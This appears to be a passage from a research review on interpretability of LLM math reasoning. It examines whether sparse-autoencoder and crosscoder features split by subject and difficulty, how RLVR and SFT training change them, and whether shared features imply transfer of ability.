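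Strong models still fail olympiad problems fairly often, and more often in some subjects than in others. *MathNet* (2026) tested models on 6,400 olympiad problems. The best score in algebra was 82.9%. GPT-5 scored 79.4% in algebra, 73.0% in number theory, 64.1% in discrete mathematics and 56.3% in geometry. Newer models will probably do better, but GPT-5's 23-point gap between algebra and geometry shows that problems at the same contest level can differ in difficulty for a model.

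Human difficulty grades also don't reliably match how hard a problem is for a model. In *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026), a model with three billion parameters solved 67% to 68% of level 3 algebra problems but only 43% to 46% of level 3 geometry problems, depending on its training data. *Atomic Thinking of LLMs* (2025) reports that models sometimes did better on harder topology problems than on easier ones. It also reports that geometry and topology were rare in the training data of the open models it examined. A subject can therefore be hard for a model because the model saw little of it in training, whatever grade people give its problems.

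Researchers can match subjects by human difficulty grade or by the model's pass rate, but usually not by both. If they match by grade, the model will fail more often on the hard geometry problems than on the hard algebra problems, while matching by pass rate tends to select geometry problems that people find easier. Comparing both ways is useful because a split that appears under only one kind of matching may come from the matching itself.

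### What changes along with difficulty

Harder problems also use different words, perhaps because they include more advanced topics. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained a baseline to predict difficulty using only the words in a problem, giving more weight to rarer ones. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.72 to 0.74 with human difficulty, not much lower than that of probes trained on activations. A feature that separates easy from hard AMC problems could therefore be responding to vocabulary.

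The length of the problem statement was a much weaker predictor, with a correlation of 0.15. The *SKYLENAGE Technical Report* (2025) lists the ten problems with the lowest average accuracy in one of its benchmarks. Their statements run from 20 to 297 characters, and the shortest belongs to the hardest problem, which no model solved. But Lugoloobi and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B wrote longer solutions to problems that people find harder, even when it could solve them reliably.

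Six of the ten problems in the SKYLENAGE list are classed as algebra and three as number theory, though algebra was the easiest subject in *MathNet*. Algebra may be so common in the list partly because of how many algebra problems the benchmark contains. Still, a researcher who took the hardest problems from each benchmark could get quite different mixtures of subjects.

Notation can also change as problems get harder. Cheng and colleagues examined the tokens on which their model's 20 leading features were active. Numbers made up 17.0% of these tokens on the easy set, 20.5% on the medium set and 8.0% on the hard set. Ordinary words rose from 28.2% on the easy set to 37.7% on the hard set. They interpret this as a move from calculation to more conceptual reasoning. However, the easy and medium sets contain only problems with integer answers, while the hard set comes from a more varied collection,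 so answer format may explain some of the change.

Several of these differences can appear in a single direction of a model's activations. One direction that Kang and colleagues found has short, routine calculations in arithmetic, algebra and basic calculus at one end. At the other end are long olympiad-style solutions, many of them in geometry, with proofs and constructions instead of single numerical answers. A researcher who compared easy algebra with hard geometry might find a large change along this direction without learning whether difficulty, subject, length, style or answer type caused it.

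The mix of activities in a solution also depends on the subject. *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (2025) divides models' solutions to olympiad-level problems into activities. Verification takes up 19.6% of tokens in geometry and 13.5% in number theory, while planning takes up about 8% in both. If a checking feature were equally active during verification in both subjects and silent otherwise, its average activation over all tokens would be 45% higher in geometry. That difference might put it among the top features for geometry but not for number theory.

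Finally, models fail more often on harder problems. A stuck model may repeat itself or express doubt in much the same way in any subject, which would raise the overlap between hard problems. A direction that represents difficulty could also raise this overlap. *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* found a direction that sorts DeepMath problems by difficulty and places grade-school problems at the easier end. If such a direction were active on hard geometry and hard number theory, it would look like a general reasoning feature even if it represented only difficulty. Such directions may also affect performance, since Lugoloobi and Russell found that steering models towards the "easier" end improved their accuracy.

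### A grid of subjects and difficulty levels

A fair test would sort problems into a grid by subject and difficulty. Each cell would contain the same number of problems, all with the same kind of short answer, and contribute the same number of solution tokens. Researchers would randomly split each cell's problems in half and select features from each half separately.

At each level of difficulty, researchers could then measure two overlaps. The first is between half of the geometry problems and half of the number theory problems. The second is between the two halves of a single subject, averaged over both subjects, and it shows roughly how much agreement to expect between samples of this size when the subject is the same. Dividing the first overlap by the second corrects for much of the disagreement that has nothing to do with subject.

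The numbers in this example are invented:

| | Overlap between subjects | Overlap within a subject | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problems | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| Hard problems, first scenario | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| Hard problems, second scenario | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.67 |

In both scenarios, the overlap between subjects falls from 0.20 to 0.08 as problems get harder. In the first, two samples of hard geometry problems still overlap fairly well, so the drop is mostly a difference between subjects, and features have split by subject. In the second, the overlap between two samples of geometry problems falls by the same factor as the overlap between subjects, so the measurements have become noisier and there is no evidence of a split.

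The correction isn't exact for the Jaccard index. Suppose each subject uses 100 features and the two subjects have 80 in common. If every sample finds all 100, the overlap is 80/120 between subjects and 1 within a subject, so the ratio is 0.67. If each sample instead finds each feature independently half the time, two samples from different subjects will share about 20 of their 50 features, and two from the same subject will share about 25. The overlaps are then 20/80 and 25/75, and the ratio rises to 0.75 although the model hasn't changed. Extra noise on hard problems could therefore hide a small split.

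The Dice coefficient avoids this because its denominator doesn't depend on how many features the lists share. In the same example, the Dice ratio is 0.8 with or without the noise. For the table's three rows, it would be 0.72, 0.38 and 0.69, which leads to the same conclusions.

Low overlap within a subject can come from the variety of its problems as well as from noise. Hard geometry problems may need many different techniques, such as inversion or coordinates, so two small samples could use different features. In the second scenario, features might then be splitting by technique instead of by subject. To check, researchers could compare the features used in two sets of attempts at the same hard problems. If these overlap closely but the features from two sets of different problems don't, the variety of the problems is responsible.

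Like the plain overlap, the ratio can't distinguish hypothesis (b), the split by subject, from hypothesis (c), the division of labour, because extra content features also lower it. To tell them apart, researchers would need to fill the grid separately for process and content features. Under (c), the ratio for process features should stay high. They would also need to ablate a feature found in one subject and measure how much performance drops in the other subject at each difficulty level.

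Researchers need to decide how to handle failed attempts. Using only correct solutions keeps the hard cells from being dominated by confused text, but correct solutions to very hard problems are rare and may include lucky guesses. Researchers could instead have the model read correct reference solutions. Every cell would then contain sound reasoning, but the experiment would show which features the model uses to follow a solution, and these may differ from the ones it uses to find one. A compromise is to use problems the model solves only some of the time, so that researchers can analyse its correct and incorrect attempts separately.

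The grid needs many problems because it has 35 cells, one for each of seven subjects at each of five levels. MATH-500 averages only 14 problems per cell, or seven per half. The full collection of 12,500 averages 357 per cell, but the problems are spread unevenly. *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* reports accuracies for level 1 number theory that are all multiples of 1/30, so that cell of the test apparently had only 30 problems. With so few problems, the ratio could be unstable. In the first scenario, raising the overlap between subjects from 0.08 to 0.12 would raise the ratio from 0.33 to 0.50. Researchers should therefore repeat the random division many times and also resample the problems to see how much the ratio varies.

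### One leading feature in three contests

Cheng and colleagues measured SAE features on easy, medium and hard problems. They used layer 13 of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with a dictionary trained on the model's solutions to DeepMath problems. The easy set was 40 AMC problems from 2023, the medium set was 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, and the hard set was 503 problems from OlympiadBench.

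The most active feature was number 4416, the "reasoning monitor" from the suppression experiment. Its activation was 75.2 on easy problems, 72.8 on medium ones and 73.9 on hard ones, while the next most active feature reached only about 53. Feature 4416 also accounted for 82% of the 100 tokens with the highest activations among the 20 leading features on the easy set, 96% on the medium set and 100% on the hard set. Cheng and colleagues concluded that the model relies on the same pathway whatever the difficulty.

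The stable activation is reasonable evidence that one feature remains active as problems get harder. The rising share is much weaker evidence, because the sets differ greatly in size. The top 100 tokens from a larger set are more extreme, so they tend to come from whichever feature has the highest peak activations.

For example, suppose feature A exceeds 70 on one token in a thousand and feature B on one in ten thousand. Above 80, the rates are one in ten thousand for A and one in a million for B. In a set of 100,000 tokens, about 100 activations of A and 10 of B exceed 70, so A's share of the top tokens is about 91%. In a set of a million tokens, about 100 activations of A and one of B exceed 80, so A's share is about 99%. A's share rises even though each feature's activation rates are the same in both sets. Drawing the same number of tokens from each set would remove this effect.

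The same pattern appeared when Cheng and colleagues made the model answer without writing out its reasoning. The leading feature's share rose from 37% to 83% and then 100%. They interpret this as the model adapting its strategy to the difficulty, but the growing number of problems could again explain at least part of the rise.

Cheng and colleagues' hard set may not have been the hardest for their model. OlympiadBench includes questions from the Gaokao, the Chinese university entrance exam, as well as from the IMO. In *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), six trained versions of a smaller mathematics model solved 31% to 33% of OlympiadBench but only 7% to 17% of AIME 2024. Cheng and colleagues used a different model and their own selection of problems, so the order may differ, but their medium set could well have had a lower pass rate than their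 hard set.

Their choice of features also favours stability. They took the 20 features with the highest average activity over the three sets, so a feature that reached 60 on hard problems and was inactive on the others would average only 20. They also didn't separate geometry from number theory. A stable reasoning monitor fits hypothesis (a), the general core, but also (c), and even (b) if most other features split by subject.

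### Do activations become more concentrated?

Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, studied difficulty across many subjects, but they measured coordinates of the activation instead of features. They took the last layer's activation at the final token of the prompt, before the model generated any text, and calculated the share of its squared length that came from the largest 10% of its coordinates. A higher share means a sparser activation.

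In Qwen2.5-7B, this share rose steadily from level 1 to level 5 of MATH-500. The correlation with level was above 0.89, but the trend holds for averages and is noisy for individual problems. The same trend appeared in 10,000 DeepMath problems.

In another experiment, Jin and colleagues took ten-option multiple-choice questions from 14 disciplines and made them harder by adding five or ten plausible wrong answers. Activations became sparser in almost every discipline. This is a better control than comparing different contests, because each question serves as its own baseline. But the extra answers also make the prompt longer, and in a separate experiment they found that longer contexts produce sparser activations too. Adding the same number of obviously wrong answers would show how much of the effect comes from length.

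They suggest that familiarity explains the pattern. In a small model they trained on artificial facts and rules, activations became more concentrated early in training, then spread out again as the model mastered its training data. Activations for inputs unlike the training data stayed slightly more concentrated. Among the fully specified model sizes, only the largest showed a clear trend, and the difference was small. At that model's last reported checkpoint, the largest 5% of activation coordinates accounted for 29.6% of the activations' squared length for memorised facts and 30.1% for unfamiliar combinations of rules.

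A sparser activation doesn't necessarily contain fewer features. In the toy dictionary from the first section, one unit of "remainder" gives the activation (0, 1), with all of its squared length in one coordinate. One unit of "checking a step" gives (0.6, 0.8), with 64% in the larger coordinate. Each activation contains one feature, but the first is sparser. Sparsity also doesn't show whether subjects share anything, because activations for hard geometry and hard number theory could concentrate on the same few coordinates or on different ones.

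### Similarity between models

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, asked whether different models represent hard problems more or less similarly than easy ones. They used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two models' activations on the same set of problems. Let X and Y be tables of activations from the two models, with one row per problem and one column per coordinate, after subtracting each column's average. Then

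CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. CKA is 1 if the models arrange the problems in the same way, up to rotation and overall scale, and 0 if their activations have no linear relationship.

Suppose three models represent four problems: easy geometry, hard geometry, easy number theory and hard number theory. Model A has one coordinate, with values 1, 1, −1 and −1, so it separates the subjects. Model B has one coordinate, with values 1, −1, 1 and −1, so it separates easy from hard. The CKA between A and B is 0. Model C has both coordinates, so it separates the problems by both subject and difficulty. Its CKA with A is 16 / (4 × √32), or about 0.71.

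Usama and Chang applied this to 14 models and 800 problems, with 200 each from grade-school mathematics, science, commonsense reasoning and questions about common misconceptions. They defined difficulty by how many of the models answered correctly. The models were more alike on hard problems, with an average CKA between models of 0.897 on the 201 problems that at most four models solved, compared with 0.830 on the 224 that at least ten solved.

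In mathematics, however, the pattern reversed, with a CKA of 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that there are few correct ways to do arithmetic, so models that succeed tend to use similar methods, but they note that they proposed this explanation after seeing the result. There were also only 200 mathematics problems, an average of 67 for each of the three difficulty levels, and CKA can be inflated when there are few problems relative to the number of coordinates.

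The combined result may partly reflect the mix of subjects. The difference between hard and easy problems was +0.067 for all problems together, but the differences within the four domains were +0.110, +0.084, +0.007 and −0.122, which average only +0.02. If the hard and easy groups contain different proportions of each domain, similarity between models could change even if difficulty had no effect within any domain.

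High CKA also doesn't mean that models reason alike. Untrained models with random weights had a higher average CKA (0.864) than trained ones (0.612), so the architecture accounts for much of the similarity. The activations came from the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. When Usama and Chang removed the directions that best predicted whether a model would answer correctly, only 1.5% to 5.5% of answers changed, depending on the problems used.

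These results compare models with each other, not subjects within a model. CKA can't directly compare geometry with number theory, because it needs both sets of activations to come from the same problems. Still, the reversal in mathematics suggests filling the grid for several models. If models represent hard mathematics less similarly than easy mathematics, a split between subjects found in one model may not appear in another.

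### The closest existing tests

Nobody seems to have published a study that compares reasoning features across both subject and difficulty, although such results could exist in an appendix or under another name. Several studies cover part of this comparison.

*Query-Adaptive Neuron Steering for LLMs* (2026) compares subjects without varying difficulty. It measures how much each subject's 500 most active neurons in a layer overlap with those of other subjects. At layer 5, almost all pairs of subjects overlap heavily. At layers 15 and 25, similar subjects still share many neurons but dissimilar ones share far fewer, with the clearest separation at layer 25. At layer 35, overlap rises again. A single-layer study like Cheng and colleagues' could therefore miss a split that is clear ten layers later. Harder problems might also move the separation to a different layer, so the grid should cover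 several layers.

*Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?* (2026) gives examples of neurons that look specialised within mathematics. Amplifying one neuron in layer 14 of Qwen2.5-Math-7B made the model write numbers and other tokens associated with arithmetic and algebra. Amplifying one in layer 10 made it write words such as "cube", "square" and "round". These neurons affect vocabulary, but that doesn't show that the layer 10 neuron helps solve geometry problems, or that it matters more for hard ones.

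*An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability* varied difficulty and wording but not subject. It used 264 short mathematics questions, from simple to hard, written in symbols, in words or as prose. In Gemma 2 9B, the activity of "specialist" mathematics features was related to accuracy in nine of twelve combinations of wording and layer. But ablating a specialist feature changed the output in only two of twelve cases, so most of the relationship may come from how the questions were written.

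*Limits of Difficulty Scaling* sorts problems by both subject and difficulty, as this question requires, but reports only accuracy. It could show which subjects become harder fastest, but not whether they share features, because accuracy can fall equally in two subjects whether they use the same features or different ones. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* examines features and groups them by the difficulty of the problems that strengthened them during training, but not by mathematical subject.

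## What training does to reasoning features

Researchers can also study difficulty by training some copies of a model on easy problems and others on hard ones, then comparing which features become stronger. If reasoning splits by subject as problems get harder, training on hard problems should strengthen features specific to geometry or number theory, not just features that help with any proof.

### Training on easy, medium and hard problems

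*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* mostly uses Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and the competition problems of Hendrycks and colleagues. The researchers had the model attempt each problem eight times, then classed problems as easy if it solved them every time, hard if it never solved them, and medium otherwise. They then trained a separate copy of the model on each group.

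Training weights each attempt by its advantage, as in Li and colleagues' method, so a correct answer counts for more when the other attempts in its group fail. If four of eight attempts are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 1. If only one is correct, its advantage is 2.65. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards.

Hard problems therefore affect training only when a later attempt succeeds. If the model's true pass rate on a problem is 5%, it will fail all eight initial attempts 66% of the time. Each later group of eight then has a 34% chance of including a success, and that success counts heavily even if the model reached the answer by luck.

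The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, in percent.

| Training problems | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.91 | 36.13 | 21.30 |
| All | 37.63 | 46.68 | 20.81 |
| Easy | 33.57 | 42.99 | 20.80 |
| Medium | 38.08 | 47.64 | 21.29 |
| Hard | 31.88 | 35.45 | 19.74 |

Training on hard problems clearly helped the two Qwen models least. It is much less certain that medium problems helped more than the full set. In the smallest model, the difference was 0.45 points, but the copy trained on medium problems solved four AIME problems instead of three, which alone added 0.67 points to its average.

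The researchers also trained copies of the model on one problem each, using ten problems from each group. The original model solved 64.0% of MATH-500. Copies trained on an easy or medium problem solved between 64.6% and 72.0%, while those trained on a hard problem solved between 48.0% and 71.4%. In one harmful case, the model answered a geometry problem about parallel lines with only "40". The answer was correct, so the checker rewarded it, and the model learned to skip its reasoning. Its average response shrank from 511 tokens to 46, and its MATH-500 accuracy fell from 65.0% to 48.4%.

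A problem can count as hard here without being advanced. The harmful examples include a question about the price of three dozen eggs, for which the model gave both 18 and 18.00. Another asks for the cost of pills over 14 days, but its reference answer covers only one day. A model can fail a problem eight times because of the answer format or a wrong reference answer, so the features strengthened by training on hard problems aren't necessarily features for advanced mathematics.

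### Features that only hard training strengthens

To follow features through training, the researchers used a temporal SAE with 24,576 features. It resembles a Top-K SAE, but an extra loss term encourages part of the dictionary to keep similar values on neighbouring tokens. These features should be better suited to tracking a stretch of reasoning than a single word. The researchers trained this SAE once, on layer 16 of the final model trained on all the problems. They then applied it unchanged to the copies trained on each group, so they didn't have to compare separate dictionaries.

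At each checkpoint, they calculated ReasonScore, which compares a feature's activity around typical reasoning words with its activity elsewhere. They called a feature "unique emerging" for one group of problems if it met two conditions:

- When the model trains on that group, the score must rise fairly steadily, with a rank correlation above 0.55 between score and training step. The gain from early to late training must also be in the top 0.5%.
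- When the model trains on either of the other groups, the correlation must be below 0.30 and the gain no more than half as large.

Five features met these conditions for easy problems, four for medium ones and 35 for hard ones. The paper concludes that hard problems activate features that easier ones don't.

However, the criteria could produce this imbalance even if hard training added no more features than the others. The top 0.5% is about 123 features, whichever group the model trains on. Suppose easy and medium training strengthen 100 of the same features. Each can then have at most 23 unique features, while hard training could have up to 123 if it strengthens mostly different ones. The difference would arise because easy and medium training resemble each other. Some features may also meet the criteria by chance, since a score that drifts at random often correlates with time. Repeating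 the training with another seed would show how many of these there are.

Only five of the 35 features have a clear interpretation, based on the words that their directions make more likely:

- "implies" and "conclude"
- "denote" and "assume"
- "achievable" and "constructions"
- "strengthening"
- "maximize"

The paper describes the other 30 as most likely statistical artefacts. The easy list has one clearly interpretable feature, which promotes "lemma" and "claim". The medium list has little beyond a feature for the phrase "set forth" and one for a template used in Chinese questions. So the ratio of interpretable features is about five to one, not 35 to five.

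None of the five features belongs to a particular subject. A proof in geometry or number theory can introduce a hypothesis, draw an implication or show that a construction exists. The five look like process features, which fits hypothesis (c), the division of labour, better than (b), the split by subject. The features closest to individual subjects came from training on all the problems together. Some of the 26 features that emerged in that run promote "odd", "rotation" or "partition".

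Training on hard problems also strengthened features for surface patterns, including the letters that name points in geometry, subscripts in formulas, and filler words such as "is". It suppressed more existing reasoning features than training on easy or medium problems did. The feature for point letters is the closest to a geometry feature in these results, but it responds to notation. The study therefore provides some evidence of features specific to difficulty, but no evidence of a split by subject.

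### Features that every kind of training strengthens

The same paper reports a large set of features that become stronger whichever problems the model trains on, though it gives no count. They mostly follow variable definitions, conclusion markers and words for cause and effect. They strengthened fastest with training on easy problems and slowest with training on hard problems, which also left them with the lowest average score.

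These features could be part of a general core, or they could just reflect shared wording such as "let" and "therefore". A table cited in support covers the whole dictionary, not just the universal features. It shows that 16,187 of the 24,576 features reach their highest value on one of just 200 tokens. The figure for an ordinary SAE was similar, at 16,783, so the temporal version doesn't seem to make features much less dependent on individual words. Some of this dependence is unavoidable because a few common tokens make up much of any mathematical solution.

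The paper also claims that RLVR creates some reasoning features from scratch. Thirteen features had ReasonScores near zero on all the problems at the start of training and clearly positive ones at the end. One is active on the phrase that introduces the final answer, and another on openings such as "Identify the condition". But a feature that is equally active around reasoning words and elsewhere also has a ReasonScore near zero, so the rise could reflect a change in where the model uses an existing feature. This would fit Venhoff and colleagues' hybrid-model experiment, in which a base model could already carry out many kinds of reasoning step.

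To test whether the features matter, the researchers used them as a training signal. Their method gives more weight to tokens that precede larger changes in reasoning features. When all eight attempts at a problem receive the same reward, it ranks them by the activity of those features. The trained model averaged 38.40% on the five benchmarks, compared with 36.67% for ordinary training on all problems in the same experiment. Two extra AIME problems account for 1.33 points of the 1.73-point difference. Training with random features as the signal would test whether the choice of features mattered.

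All the feature results come from one layer of a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The dictionary comes from the model trained on all the problems, so it may lack a feature that arises only from training on hard problems, or may represent it as a mixture of other features.

The original problems have subject labels, so testing directly for a split would be fairly simple. Researchers could train one copy of the model on hard geometry, another on hard number theory, and a third on a separate sample of hard geometry. They could then apply the same dictionary to all three copies as they process the same solutions. Under (b), training should strengthen many of the same features in the two geometry copies and different ones in the number theory copy. Repeating this with easy problems would show whether the difference grows with difficulty.

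### Imitation and rewards

The kind of training may matter as much as the problems. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) compared SFT with RLVR using the same base models, mainly Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B, and the same 47,000 mathematics problems. The SFT solutions came from the larger Qwen3-32B, and all had correct final answers.

Shi and colleagues trained crosscoders on the middle layer of each base model and its trained versions, using 200 million tokens of reasoning text and 200 million of general text. To measure how specific each feature is to the trained model, they used the same ratio as Baek and Tegmark, which is 0.5 for an equally shared feature. Most features were close to 0.5 after either kind of training, but after SFT a substantial number scored above 0.8, and some approached 1. Others approached 0, meaning that SFT had almost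 removed them. After RLVR, few features were near either extreme. Shi and colleagues call the SFT features specialised, meaning specific to the trained model rather than to a subject.

A single crosscoder for the base, SFT and RLVR models showed the same pattern. Its score is a feature's length in one model divided by the sum of its lengths in all three. The pairwise result also held in Llama 3.1 8B.

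The features also seemed to develop faster with SFT than with RLVR. Shi and colleagues saved five checkpoints during each kind of training and listed the 50 most model-specific features at each. With SFT, many of the same features stayed on the list from early in training. With RLVR, consecutive lists shared almost no features until near the end.

Ranking errors may explain part of this turnover. Small errors in the scores could replace nearly all the top RLVR features if those features, along with hundreds of others, score between 0.55 and 0.56. The same errors wouldn't change the SFT list much if its top features score around 0.9 and most others around 0.5. The comparison also requires matching features between separately trained crosscoders. When comparing SFT with RLVR, the paper warns that the same feature number can refer to different features in different crosscoders.

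The SFT and RLVR runs used the same problems but differed in more than the kind of training. The learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the model's weights, was 50 times higher for SFT. SFT also taught the model to write like a different model, which probably changes features for style as well as reasoning. This SFT run changed the models' activations more than this RLVR run did, but the results don't show that it split reasoning into more parts.

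*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models* instead reports that SFT on worked reasoning mostly repurposes features the base model already has, while suppressing some that only the base model uses. The model did not learn to reason when the researchers blocked training from changing the shared features, but it did when they protected the features found only in the base model. On this account, the new features that appear after SFT may not be responsible for the model's reasoning.

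### Features that carry over to other tasks

Shi and colleagues then looked for features that explain why training on mathematics improved answers to other questions. From each of five multiple-choice benchmarks on science, medicine and common sense, they took the questions that the RLVR model answered correctly and the base model answered incorrectly. They calculated how much more active each feature was in the RLVR model at the final token, and kept features whose difference exceeded 20% of the largest difference. Fifty features met this threshold on all five benchmarks in the Qwen3 model, and 16 did in the Qwen2.5 model. The lists for some pairs of benchmarks overlapped by more than 80%.

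They set these features to zero in the RLVR models and amplified them to a fixed value of 3.0 in the base models. The table shows the change in accuracy on the selected questions, in percentage points. They chose the features without using LogiQA or PIQA, which test logic and physical common sense.

| Benchmark | Zeroed, Qwen3-4B | Zeroed, Qwen2.5-7B | Amplified, Qwen3-4B | Amplified, Qwen2.5-7B |
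|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | −46.2 | −21.9 | +36.3 | +12.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | −43.9 | −24.4 | +36.0 | +24.4 |
| HeadQA | −21.2 | −23.8 | +21.2 | +14.3 |
| SciQ | −14.0 | −44.4 | +38.0 | +55.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | −33.3 | −20.0 | +33.3 | +40.0 |
| LogiQA | −24.5 | −24.0 | +23.3 | +24.0 |
| PIQA | −17.6 | −11.8 | +28.2 | +32.9 |

The choice of questions makes the size of these changes hard to interpret. The RLVR model starts with every selected question right and the base model starts with every question wrong, so an intervention can only lower the RLVR model's score and raise the base model's. If amplification only made the base model guess, it would get about a quarter of the four-option LogiQA questions and half of the two-option PIQA questions right. The reported gains are about equal to guessing on LogiQA and below it on PIQA. Some other gains, especially the 55.6 points on SciQ,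 are well above what guessing would produce.

Shi and colleagues do not report a control with random features or the effect on accuracy across all questions, including those the base model already answered correctly.

Even if these features help across all the benchmarks, they may do something simple. The Qwen3 base model performed at chance level on CommonsenseQA, so RLVR might have taught it how to select an option rather than how to reason about the question. Choosing only features that appear on all five lists also guarantees that the final set looks general. The high overlap between the lists is better evidence that the benchmarks share features, but it comes from short multiple-choice questions and doesn't show whether different subjects within mathematics share them.

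### How much of the change involves reasoning?

A crosscoder describes the activations of both models, including everything that training left alone. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, isolated the change itself. A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it predicts an MLP's output from its input instead of rebuilding an activation. Their adapter is a transcoder T that learns only the difference between the MLPs of two models:

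MLP after training(x) ≈ MLP before training(x) + T(x)

T(x) = D × ReLU(Ex + a) + b

Each feature of T therefore represents something that training added or changed. Hu and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the distilled reasoning model in which Cheng and colleagues found their "reasoning monitor". Their adapters have 8,192 features in each of 28 layers, about 229,000 in total. They added the adapters to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MLPs and took the rest of the network from the reasoning model. This combined model typically recovered 50% to 90% of the accuracy gain from reasoning training. Without the adapters, it wrote short solutions and showed little sign of the new reasoning style.

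Hu and colleagues asked a language model to classify 7,000 of these features based on the text that activated them and the tokens they promoted. It classified 48% as general language and 37% as technical content in mathematics, science or code. Only 8.6% appeared related to reasoning. The researchers suggest that more of the effect of reasoning training may come from domain knowledge than from new reasoning mechanisms.

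That conclusion depends on a narrow definition of reasoning. The classifier's instructions limit the category to behaviour typical of reasoning models, such as saying "wait", expressing doubt or checking an answer. They assign "therefore" to general language, and "suppose" and "let x be" to mathematics. By these rules, the hard-only features for "implies" and "assume" would probably not count as reasoning. Mathematics also made up 71% of the text, so many features would be active on technical content whatever their function. For example, a feature active on equals signs might hold a fact about algebra or help check a calculation.

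The percentages also give every feature equal weight, regardless of its effect, and they could change with another seed. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) trained ordinary transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B with different seeds. Even with a million features, only about 22,000 reappeared across seeds, and most of the stable features it found matched neurons already in the model. Adapters learn a smaller change and may be more stable, but the 8.6% is best treated as a rough estimate.

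### What hesitation features do

Hu and colleagues also examined how the model produces words such as "wait". In one AIME problem, the task is to add up all bases greater than 9 in which the number written 17 divides the number written 97. The model correctly answered 70, the sum of 21 and 49, and then its most likely next word was "Wait".

They traced which features contributed to this prediction. Most of the contribution came from features that directly promote hesitation words and features active on the prompt's formatting. They found no meaningful contribution from the number 70, or from any adapter feature that checks the answer or expresses uncertainty. At least in this case, the model's hesitation doesn't seem to have come from detecting a possible mistake.

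They then removed all 5,623 features of these two kinds, 2.4% of the total. The word "wait" fell from 5.5 to 0.5 occurrences per 1,000 tokens, and responses shrank from 7,800 tokens to 3,500. Accuracy did not change on MATH-500, AMC problems and GPQA Diamond, but fell from 26% to 20% on AIME 2025. Removing as many as 50,000 random features had less effect on hesitation and length.

The features behind hesitation are probably general, since nothing about them is tied to a subject. But on most of the benchmarks they seem to do little for accuracy. A study that counted them as reasoning features would find a general core that affects the length of solutions more than their correctness. The drop on AIME, the hardest of the four benchmarks, may mean that hesitation becomes useful when the first approach is more likely to fail. But AIME has only 30 problems here, so this needs testing on a larger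 set that varies in difficulty.

The adapters leave out changes to attention. The model also learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so RLVR might change a different mix of features.

### Are features specific to the trained model important?

In *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal*, Fujisawa and Kondo tested whether the features that crosscoders single out are responsible for what a model learned. They compared Qwen3-4B with a version trained on mathematics by reinforcement learning. The features most specific to one model reappeared in crosscoders trained with other seeds. But in 100 paired comparisons, ablating these features did not have a detectably greater effect on the task than a random intervention of the same magnitude.

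They also ran two controls that compared the base model with itself. When both sides of the crosscoder received identical activations, none of 12 crosscoders produced any strongly model-specific features. When the two sides received different halves of the data, the crosscoders produced 50 to 200 times as many as in the comparison with the trained model. These features were about as stable across seeds as those from that comparison, even though both sides came from the same model. A high score can therefore reflect any systematic difference between the two sets of activations, not necessarily a new ability.

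Stability across seeds rules out one kind of artefact, but it doesn't show that a feature does anything useful. The result covers only one model and one training method, and 100 comparisons could easily miss an effect of a few percentage points. The important changes might also be spread over many shared features, each changing too little to stand out.

Model-specific features do seem to have effects in other settings. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (Shportko, Bhokare et al., 2026) reports a compact set of features that mediate a model's ability to call external tools after reinforcement learning. The paper uses a crosscoder that reserves part of its dictionary for features found in only one model. Calling a tool requires a fixed format, so a few features could plausibly control it. A solution to a competition problem depends on many different steps, so there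 may be no similarly small set of features that controls it.

The controls also suggest another explanation for why the models had more model-specific features after SFT than after RLVR. SFT trained the models on another model's writing, which would shift their activations on a wide range of text, and a crosscoder could represent that shift as many new features. The larger number may therefore reflect how far the activations moved rather than how the models divide up their reasoning.

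## From shared features to transfer of ability

If training on geometry strengthens a feature for checking special cases, and the model uses the same feature in number theory, it should also get better at number theory. If the model has a separate checking feature for number theory, only its geometry should improve. Neither inference is reliable, although much of the interest in shared features rests on them.

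### Why sharing and transfer can come apart

Even when two subjects share a reasoning feature, missing knowledge may limit how much ability transfers between them. Suppose that solving a problem takes two steps, recalling the right theorem and checking the special cases, and that the chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each step. The model recalls the theorem 90% of the time in geometry and 30% of the time in number theory, and uses the same feature to check special cases correctly 50% of the time in both. It would then solve 45% of the geometry problems and 15% of the number theory problems. If training on geometry raises checking to 80% in both subjects, the scores rise to 72% and 24%. Geometry gains 27 points and number theory only 9, because the model recalls the right theorem less often in number theory.

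Sharing can also do harm. Let g₁ be the gradient of the model's loss on geometry and g₂ the gradient of its loss on number theory. A small training step of size η on geometry changes the loss on number theory by about

−η (g₁ · g₂)

If the subjects depend on different weights, for example with g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (0, 1), the product is 0 and nothing transfers. If they depend on the same weights, an effect is likely, but its direction depends on whether they need the same change. With g₁ = (1, 1) and g₂ = (1, 0.5), the product is 1.5 and number theory improves. If g₂ is instead (−1, 0.5), the product is −0.5 and number theory gets worse.

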